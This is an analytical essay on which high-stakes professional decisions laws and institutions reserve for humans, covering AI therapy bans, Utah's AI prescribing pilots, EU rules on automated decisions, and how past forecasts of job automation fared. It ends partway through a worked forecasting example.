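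Illinois social workers were defending their own work when they supported the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025. Under the act, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may still handle appointments and billing, keep notes (with the client's written consent if it records the session) and draft treatment plans that the professional reviews and approves. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

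The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers called Illinois's bill prohibiting AI therapy its own initiative when the Senate passed it 56–0 (*NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously*, 2025). In announcing the law, the state's licensing department, IDFPR, described it as protecting patients and, in the same sentence, the jobs of thousands of mental health workers (*Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Supporters of such rules seldom state the income motive so plainly.

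The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. Someone in Chicago can probably still tell a general-purpose chatbot about a panic attack, provided the company doesn't offer it as therapy. For the public, the law therefore restricts what can be called therapy more firmly than what people can discuss with a chatbot. Nevada's law restricts such claims directly by barring companies from presenting their software as capable of providing mental health care, as HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services* explains.

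Therapy doesn't strictly qualify as a defended function yet. In a trial Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list, but the researchers didn't compare the chatbot with human therapists.

### Lawyers and judges

American states let only licensed lawyers practise law, and lawyers and judges largely decide what counts as practising it. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and leases, as unauthorised practice. Within months the Texas legislature legalised such programs, provided they carry a clear notice that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

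AI has had a harder time getting into courtrooms. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

England requires a licence for fewer legal tasks, and anyone may give legal advice. In May 2025 its Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose software pursues unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software handles most of a routine claim, but named solicitors sign off on the work and answer for it. The software may not propose case law, an area where language models are prone to inventing citations.

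Judges write many of the rules about AI in judging, and they have consistently reserved the decision for themselves. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing but not treat it as decisive. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may serve as a reference but may not replace a judge's decision. Guidance for judges in England lets them use AI to summarise documents but holds them personally responsible for whatever they issue. These very different legal systems may agree partly because judges in each were regulating their own work.

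People who settle a dispute outside court can choose to let AI help decide it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper. A human arbitrator reviews the result.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main rule on automated decisions, gives people the right not to face a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. The rule came from legislators concerned about privacy, not from pressure by a profession, and descends partly from a 1978 French law that forbade courts to judge someone's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile.

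AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate a decision covered by the article if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it, or the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider. On either basis, a German bank can let software refuse a loan by itself, but it needs someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

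In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the ban. A draft by the member states dropped the change a few months later, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Any change still needs the European Parliament's consent.

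Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that score borrowers, screen job applicants or assist judges. Developers must build them so that a person can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, override their output and stop them. For most of these systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a lender could run one at level 4 with a trained employee monitoring it. But for most uses of software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

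This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU published an amendment on 24 July, and the law firm Cooley says it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for these systems as 2 December 2027. A forecaster who relied on the original text of the Act would have predicted a date 16 months too early.

### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the field agrees, and can extend the waiver twice. Its director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that doctors see the lines between medical roles as "kind of sacred", and that his department redraws such lines all the time.

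The first medical pilot involves Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fortune (2026) described it in January as prescribing with "no doctor required". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after the launch, which put the pilot at level 2 rather than the level 4 described in the press.

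In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend its pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription refills. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reminded the board that its role was advisory and that physicians were still reviewing every refill. The state has since tightened the terms. Originally, the AI could have started sending refills straight to pharmacies after 250 reviewed prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Utah's doctors had some influence over the terms but could not stop the pilot, whereas Illinois's social workers got the law they asked for.

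In October 2026 Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further and issue new prescriptions for mild or moderate acne. Adults photograph their faces from five angles and answer questions about their health. The app can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must refer severe cases and turn away anyone who is pregnant. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) reports the company's own account, which sets out three stages.

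| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks | 2 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks | 4 |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician checks a monthly sample of 10%, plus every side effect or case the app refers | None given | 4 |

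ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a tighter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

A 10% sample is a thin check on rare mistakes. Suppose the app treats 1,000 people a month and gets 1% of prescriptions wrong (invented figures). The 100 sampled cases would include one mistake on average, but the chance that they include none is

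0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This schedule is tolerable for an acne cream, because a wrong choice rarely does lasting harm and patients can message a physician at any time, but it would be reckless for heart medicine.

Every prescription is still issued under a human physician's licence, even in the later stages, when that physician may never have seen the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies must also carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own funds to cover claims. They may not disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Utah has delegated the judgment to AI but reserved the sign-off for a physician, as the liability explanation predicts. In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the physician Eric Bressman said of the refill pilot that the state was in effect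 giving "something that is not human a medical license". His remark describes who makes the decision, but the licence on the prescription still belongs to a person.

Federal law could still limit these pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the acne app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Even with two extensions, Doctronic's pilot must end by October 2028 and Nolla's by October 2029. After that, prescribing goes back to physicians unless Utah changes its permanent rules.

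### Human control of weapons

Governments have also promised to reserve some military decisions for people, though few of these promises are binding. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty.

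The American commitment is broader than the one from Lima because it also covers "informing" a decision, which includes detecting an attack. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and a leader has ten minutes to respond. A launch the leader personally orders would satisfy the Lima wording even if nobody had time to check the warning.

For other weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous systems requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

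Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", which is vague. The two countries have a published understanding about nuclear launches, but the only record of an agreement on other military decisions is Bessent's description of the talks.

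### Whether a signature keeps the judgment human

Many of these rules assume that a person who must approve a machine's decision will think about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the requests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Five minutes on each request would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna replied that the system didn't deny anyone care, because it covered routine, inexpensive tests that patients had already received. A law requiring only a doctor's signature would not have changed the process, because doctors were already signing every refusal.

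Other reviewers have rarely overruled software. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. In Spain, police used software to rate the danger facing women who reported domestic violence, and a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its rating in 95% of cases. American judges were much more willing to ignore risk scores. They have secure positions and the authority to decide, whereas a clerk who overrides the software may have to explain why to a supervisor.

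In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military said that its analysts had to verify every target independently.

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms by giving false reassurance.

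European courts have begun to examine whether human sign-off involves real review. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's human review of decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied to the dismissals. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score when they decide whom to lend to. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass the score along.

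Defenders of sign-off reply that it is useful even when the signer adds no judgment, because it settles who is responsible. A patient harmed by one of Utah's AI prescriptions knows whom to sue, and a company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that staff had introduced by using AI. Both judges had signed without catching the errors, but it was clear that they had to correct them and answer to the Senate committee that asked about them.

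This reply works best when the person who signs can control the system or refuse to use it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a machine they could barely influence, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A physician whose name goes on thousands of prescriptions issued by software could end up in this position. Utah reduces the danger by requiring the company to carry insurance and forbidding it to disclaim liability, so the physician isn't the only one who pays.

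An insurer or regulator could test whether reviewers are exercising judgment by planting decisions that a panel of experts has already found to be wrong. If a doctor reverses 10 of 200 planted refusals, the review catches 5% of errors. Software that wrongly refuses 4% of requests would then still wrongly refuse 3.8% after review. Utah's benchmark of 95% agreement doesn't measure judgment, because physicians who approved every prescription without reading it would score 100%. Nolla's physicians could avoid this problem by choosing a treatment from the photographs and medical history before seeing the app's choice.

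## How past forecasts of automated professions turned out

Some well-known forecasts about professions failed partly because laws reserve certain decisions for people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

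### More radiologists, better paid

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 advertised posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

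Hinton's claim about the technology has held up much better than his advice. Within seven years, AI alone outperformed most of the radiologists in Nikhil Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment, though chest X-rays are only one of many kinds of image that radiologists read.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Hinton had clarified his forecast, saying he had meant only image analysis and that radiologists would work with AI to become more efficient. This is a fair defence of his technical claim, but his advice to stop training radiologists follows only if they do little besides read images. They also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures.

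The number of radiologists depends on how much work there is as well as how much of it machines do. If the work grows by a share g and AI saves a share s of radiologists' time, hospitals need

(1 + g) × (1 − s)

times as many radiologists as before. Suppose reading takes 40% of a radiologist's time, AI cuts reading time by 30%, and the work grows by 25% (invented figures). AI then saves 12% of working time, and hospitals need 1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10 times as many people. Demand for health care did grow over the decade, because Americans got older and more of them had insurance. A 10% rise in radiologists is therefore compatible with AI doing a good deal of the reading, and the headcount is poor evidence of how much they have delegated.

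Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Where software reads scans as well as radiologists do, this rule makes the final reading a defended function. But the rule can't explain why the profession grew, because good software could let each radiologist sign many more reports a day.

Hospitals that took Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have regretted it. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so the supply of new ones would have stopped in about 2021. If 3% of radiologists retire each year (an invented figure), the country would have had 14% fewer radiologists in 2026 than in 2021.

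Some recent commentary overstates the case against Hinton. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026, with Patrick O'Donnell) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. But technologists take scans and don't interpret them, so Hinton's forecast didn't cover them. Jones and O'Donnell, who both run training programmes, also worry that AI is taking over the routine work beginners used to learn from. A profession could lose its entry-level work for years before its total numbers fell.

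### What the 47% meant

In a 2013 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Many people read the paper, which was published in a journal in 2017, as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne first had experts label a selection of occupations as automatable or not. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the experts judged whether existing or foreseeable technology could do the tasks, generally within a couple of decades. A statistical program then used these labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. The program relied on three abilities that Frey and Osborne thought machines lacked: perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social skills such as persuasion.

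In 2013, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of being automatable was above 70%, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations. They were estimating what machines could do, perhaps within a decade or two, which means by around 2033. They did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, so their estimate covers only the first of the three factors in a delegation forecast.

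The method has two weaknesses even as a measure of capability. Nobody knows the right answers for the occupations that the experts didn't label, so nobody can check how accurate the program was on them. The method also gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, although they may do different tasks. Suppose 60 of an occupation's 100 members have a risk of 75% and the other 40 have a risk of 65% (invented figures). The average is 71%, so counting by occupation puts all 100 at high risk, while counting by person puts only 60 at high risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for such differences, the share of jobs at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries.

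### Forecast risk and later employment

Broady and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's estimates with employment for 70 occupations. The record is mixed, as some of the professional and office occupations show.

| Occupation | Estimated risk | Change in US employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Brokerage clerks | 98% | −16% |
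| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +29% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | −9% |
| Management analysts | 13% | +26% |
| Journalists | 7% | −6% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | +4% |

On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and by 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. These averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so one outlier can change them. Fashion models had an estimated risk of 98%, but their number rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average. Excluding prosthodontists (dentists who replace missing teeth) would lower the low-risk average to about 5%, but low-risk occupations would still look safer.

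The ranking therefore had some value, mostly in identifying clerical work that was already shrinking, but it was a weak guide to any single occupation. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones, so guesses based on the ranking about which occupations would shrink would have been right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

A newer index was worse at forecasting employment. It rates how well Microsoft's Copilot helped with each occupation's work, based on 200,000 conversations from 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in 38 of the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1% in 35 where it was least useful. The pandemic accounts for some of this, because it hit physical work harder in 2020. The comparison also ends before coding agents came into wide use, and it covers only occupations at the two ends of the index,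 so it leaves out lawyers and accountants, among others.

Exposure rankings also go out of date. Frey and Osborne thought low-paid work requiring little education was most at risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* describes later estimates in which language models most affect well-paid work that requires a degree. Writers, editors and journalists went from Frey and Osborne's safest group to the top of the Copilot index. Employment in these three occupations changed by no more than 6% between 2019 and 2024.

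### A forecast without a date

Susskind and Susskind described two possible futures for the professions. In the first, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the second, the work gradually passes to machines, or to people who design and operate the machines and are quite unlike today's doctors and lawyers. The Susskinds expected both to continue side by side in the medium term but thought the second would dominate in the long run. They called this an existential challenge to traditional professionals.

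Their medium-term forecast, that professionals would move to new tasks instead of losing their jobs in large numbers, has held up so far. It roughly matches what happened to the librarians and the German loan consultants. Parts of the second future have arrived too. Upstart lends to most of its customers without a loan officer, and the German bank moved receptionists into the consultants' job after a short course. J. P. Morgan's COIN program scans commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that had reportedly taken lawyers about 360,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 200 lawyers.

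The grand bargain that gives professions their exclusive rights has mostly survived. Illinois strengthened it for therapists in 2025. Utah loosened it but still requires every prescription issued by AI to be under a physician's licence.

The Susskinds' long-run forecast can't be proved wrong because they never said when it would come true. Employment figures are also the wrong test, since the forecast is about how people get expert help. A country could have more lawyers than ever even if most people used software to collect small debts. Only one of the six ways of sharing expertise they describe removes people from the work altogether. The others include nurses using diagnostic software and patients advising each other online. A testable version would predict what share of people with a particular problem will solve it without a traditional professional by, say, 2035.

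### Capability came sooner than expected

By contrast, recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

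| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
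| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and he now calls that estimate "woefully off".

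Todd attributes his mistakes partly to doubts about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that look negligible can soon become high.

At least one capability forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is an unusually detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's writers and published in February 2026, put actual progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development predicted to take 12 months takes 16. This result is consistent with Todd's view that most forecasters were too slow, because hardly anyone expected AI to move faster than the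 scenario did.

### How both errors can happen at once

A forecaster can underestimate what software will be able to do and still overestimate how likely people are to delegate work to it. In an invented example, a forecaster in 2016 gives software a 50% chance of reading a certain kind of scan as well as a radiologist by 2026, and assumes that hospitals would then let it report alone. The forecast for delegation is therefore also 50%. If the software is in fact certain to succeed, but there is only a 10% chance that hospitals will find it worthwhile and regulators will allow it, then 50% is too low for capability and too high for delegation.

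The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the forecast worse. If the forecaster learns that the software is succeeding early and raises the chance of capability to 100%, the forecast of delegation also rises to 100%, which is even further from the true 10%. Todd's results are a reason to expect more from AI, but a forecaster who revises the first factor should also recheck the other two.

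Test scores can also exaggerate how much of a job AI can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train AI for the test. They gave AI models regular work from their research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they set for staff. The best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. Eight months earlier, a colleague had tried to automate his own job, and AI had failed every task. The two sets of tasks differed, but the gap between tests and real work seems to be closing quickly.

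Forecasters who considered jobs separately from AI capability predicted employment well. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd writes that none have appeared. But they underestimated how many tasks people would do with AI's help, so they expected levels 1 and 2 to arrive later than they did.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a July 2026 lecture that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He holds this view even though he takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously and expects future jobs to be radically different (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). The record so far supports him, but it can't show what would happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

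### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI experts forecast very different dates for machines outperforming people depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

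In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates for automating all tasks and all occupations were also more than 60 years apart. The dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks and respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave a later date for automating occupations than for automating tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, and imagined employers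 actually replacing people. If so, the later date is partly a forecast of when work will be delegated.

Forecasts depend on wording even within one question. People who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point for tasks 34 years away, while people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. That would stop people from quoting whichever date suits them, but it would also hide the disagreement.

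When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, the researchers most often named ones in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes their own field. Coding and mathematics then became two of the areas where AI advanced fastest. The researchers may have overrated the difficulty of their own work because they knew it in more detail than other people's.

The 2023 survey put the date for solving a famous mathematical problem at roughly 2050, and the December 2024 survey, the newest in this series, did not move it earlier. OpenAI announced its solution less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

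Most economists surveyed in a March 2026 study expected employment of general clerks and customer service clerks to fall between 2025 and 2030, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, down from 62.6% in 2025. They expect a fall to 59.2% even if progress is slow, so faster progress accounts for only a little over half of the larger drop.

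### The forecasts people remember

The best-known forecasts are a poor sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of its 11 predictions and marked one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hinton's forecast was one of the four misses. One success in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

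The website's record suggests that forecasters overestimate AI, while Todd's suggests that they underestimate it. Both can be accurate, because bold claims attract attention, whereas panels of forecasters include many cautious people. Predictions with short deadlines are also settled first, so an early tally contains too many predictions of rapid change.

A verdict of "missed" doesn't distinguish a forecast that was a few months early from one that was decades early. The Ledger counts a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss. According to Broady and colleagues, Spotify announced in February 2026 that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code. One company's announcement doesn't make the prediction true, but the prediction was much closer than the verdict implies.

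Lists of failed forecasts about automation rarely include confident predictions that a profession would keep its work. In 1997, for example, LIFFE's board wrongly gave assurances that open outcry would remain the exchange's main trading system. A list that included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the 2027 date for flying with one pilot during cruise, but left out LIFFE's forecast, would make professions look safer than they are.

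Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the occupations in advance. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes how forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did this. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. They forecast the largest losses among software developers, financial specialists and people who sell services, and gains among nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers. Frey and Osborne also put most sellers of services at high risk (85%), but the number of people in these jobs grew by 14% between 2019 and 2024.

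## Forecasting AI's role in high-stakes decisions

A forecast of how many lawyers or nurses a country will employ doesn't show who will make particular decisions. The economist Gino Gancia, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Take Your Job?*, treats important decisions alike and expects people to keep high-stakes, high-responsibility ones for themselves, at least in the near future.

People have already handed some high-stakes decisions to machines, such as how to avoid a midair collision and whether to allow a defibrillator's shock, but some forecasting models assume that high stakes keep a decision in human hands. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities on how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. Under their formula, an activity that risks serious litigation can score at most 0.3 for automation,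 and one that risks injury or death scores 0. Data scientists, by comparison, score about 0.7.

Gao and Huang chose these limits instead of estimating them from what organisations have delegated. Managers they interviewed did describe lawsuits and deaths as a different kind of risk from ordinary losses. But the formula wrongly implies that nobody would have automated collision avoidance.

### Seven decisions compared

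The table rates seven decisions on six features that could explain who ended up making them.

| Decision | Speed of feedback | Reversible? | Who bears liability | Who chooses the tool | Outside competition | Closeness to the core claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | Months | Partly | Lender | Lender | Strong | Central for loan officers | Mostly delegated |
| Bail | Up to two years, and none for people in jail | Partly | Judge takes the blame but rarely pays | Court or legislature, but judges can ignore it | None | Central for judges | Judges decide |
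| Flight engineer's job | Seconds for faults, years for accidents | Not after a crash | Airline | Airline, if the regulator approves | Strong | Central for engineers, marginal for pilots | Delegated |
| Second pilot | Years | Not after a crash | Airline | Airline, if the regulator approves | Strong, but under common rules | Marginal | Second pilot stays |
| Sedation | Seconds | Usually, if someone acts fast | Hospital, clinicians and manufacturer | Hospital, if anaesthesiologists cooperate | Weak | Central for anaesthesiologists | Maker withdrew the machine |
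| Slide screening | Hours for a second reading, years for a missed cancer | Often, at the next test | Laboratory | Laboratory | Some | Central for screeners, marginal for doctors | Partly delegated |
| Market making | Seconds to days | Yes, at a cost | Trading firm | Trading firm | Very strong | Central for floor traders | Delegated |

Whether professional work is delegated to machines correlates most closely with who chooses the tool. Lenders, laboratories and trading firms chose their own machines, paid for the machines' mistakes and kept the savings, and all of them delegated much of the work. Judges and anaesthesiologists stood to lose work but could refuse the machines. Judges could ignore a risk score, and hospitals needed their anaesthesiologists' cooperation to use Sedasys.

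The second pilot is an exception to this pattern. Airlines would choose the new cockpit and pay for any crash, as they did when they removed the flight engineer, yet the second pilot is still there. The two cases differ in the evidence available. When regulators judged the flight engineer's seat, they could look up how safely two-person jets had flown, but no large airliner has such a record with one pilot.

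Functions with fast feedback also tend to be delegated, though sedation is an exception. Doctors could see within minutes whether the Sedasys sedation machine was working, but it failed commercially, largely because hospitals gained little by using it.

Competition pushes work towards machines only if some competitor is allowed to use them. Frankfurt's exchange could trade Bund futures on screens without the agreement of London's traders. Airlines compete just as hard, but no European airline can undercut the others by flying with one pilot in cruise, because the same regulator forbids all of them from doing so.

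A task's closeness to a profession's core claim is a poor predictor of whether the profession will keep it. Floor traders and loan officers lost work they considered the heart of their jobs, while pilots have kept the second seat in the cockpit, which is much less central to theirs. Closeness also depends on whose claim is considered. Searching slides was a screener's whole profession but a minor chore to the doctors in charge of the laboratory. Closeness may matter only when the people making the claim can also refuse the tool.

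Reversibility is no better a predictor, since a crash is just as irreversible with two pilots as with one. The table also omits whether a person has time to decide, which explains why collision avoidance and defibrillation are delegated to machines.

Seven cases are too few to test six features properly. Suppose each feature were a simple yes or no, unrelated to the outcome, and divided the cases four to three, as the outcomes do if slide screening counts as delegated. One such feature would match the outcomes exactly by luck once in 35 tries. The chance that at least one of six would do so is

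1 − (34 ÷ 35)⁶ ≈ 16%

Anyone who rates these cases today knows how they ended, which can easily bias the ratings towards the known outcome. The table is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a new case. Who could refuse the machine, and would they lose work to it? Does whoever pays for the machine also get the savings? Can customers go to a competitor the rules don't cover? Has anyone delegated the same work elsewhere for long enough to leave a record?

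### A forecast as a chain

The answers feed into the chain of three probabilities that a forecaster multiplies together. For licensed work it helps to consider permission before use, because, as with Sedasys, the terms of a permit can decide whether anyone wants the machine:

P(good enough) × P(permitted, if good enough) × P(used, if good enough and permitted)

The word "if" is easy to forget. Imagine a forecaster who isn't sure how strongly doctors will oppose some AI system. If the opposition is strong, the chances of permission and of use are each 0.2, and if it is weak they are each 0.8. The forecaster thinks strong and weak opposition equally likely, averages each probability to 0.5, and multiplies them to get 0.25. The right answer is

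0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.34

The forecaster counted the doctors' opposition twice, once in the chance of permission and again in the chance of use after permission. A legislature that has granted permission has usually overcome the opposition already, so the chance of use after permission is 0.68 instead of 0.5. This mistake gets worse as the number of steps grows. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to 0.11, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

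### Renewing prescriptions by the end of 2030

Take the question of whether, in some year up to and including 2030, AI systems in the United States will renew at least a million prescriptions for chronic conditions under permanent rules, with no clinician approving each one. An illustrative forecast is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

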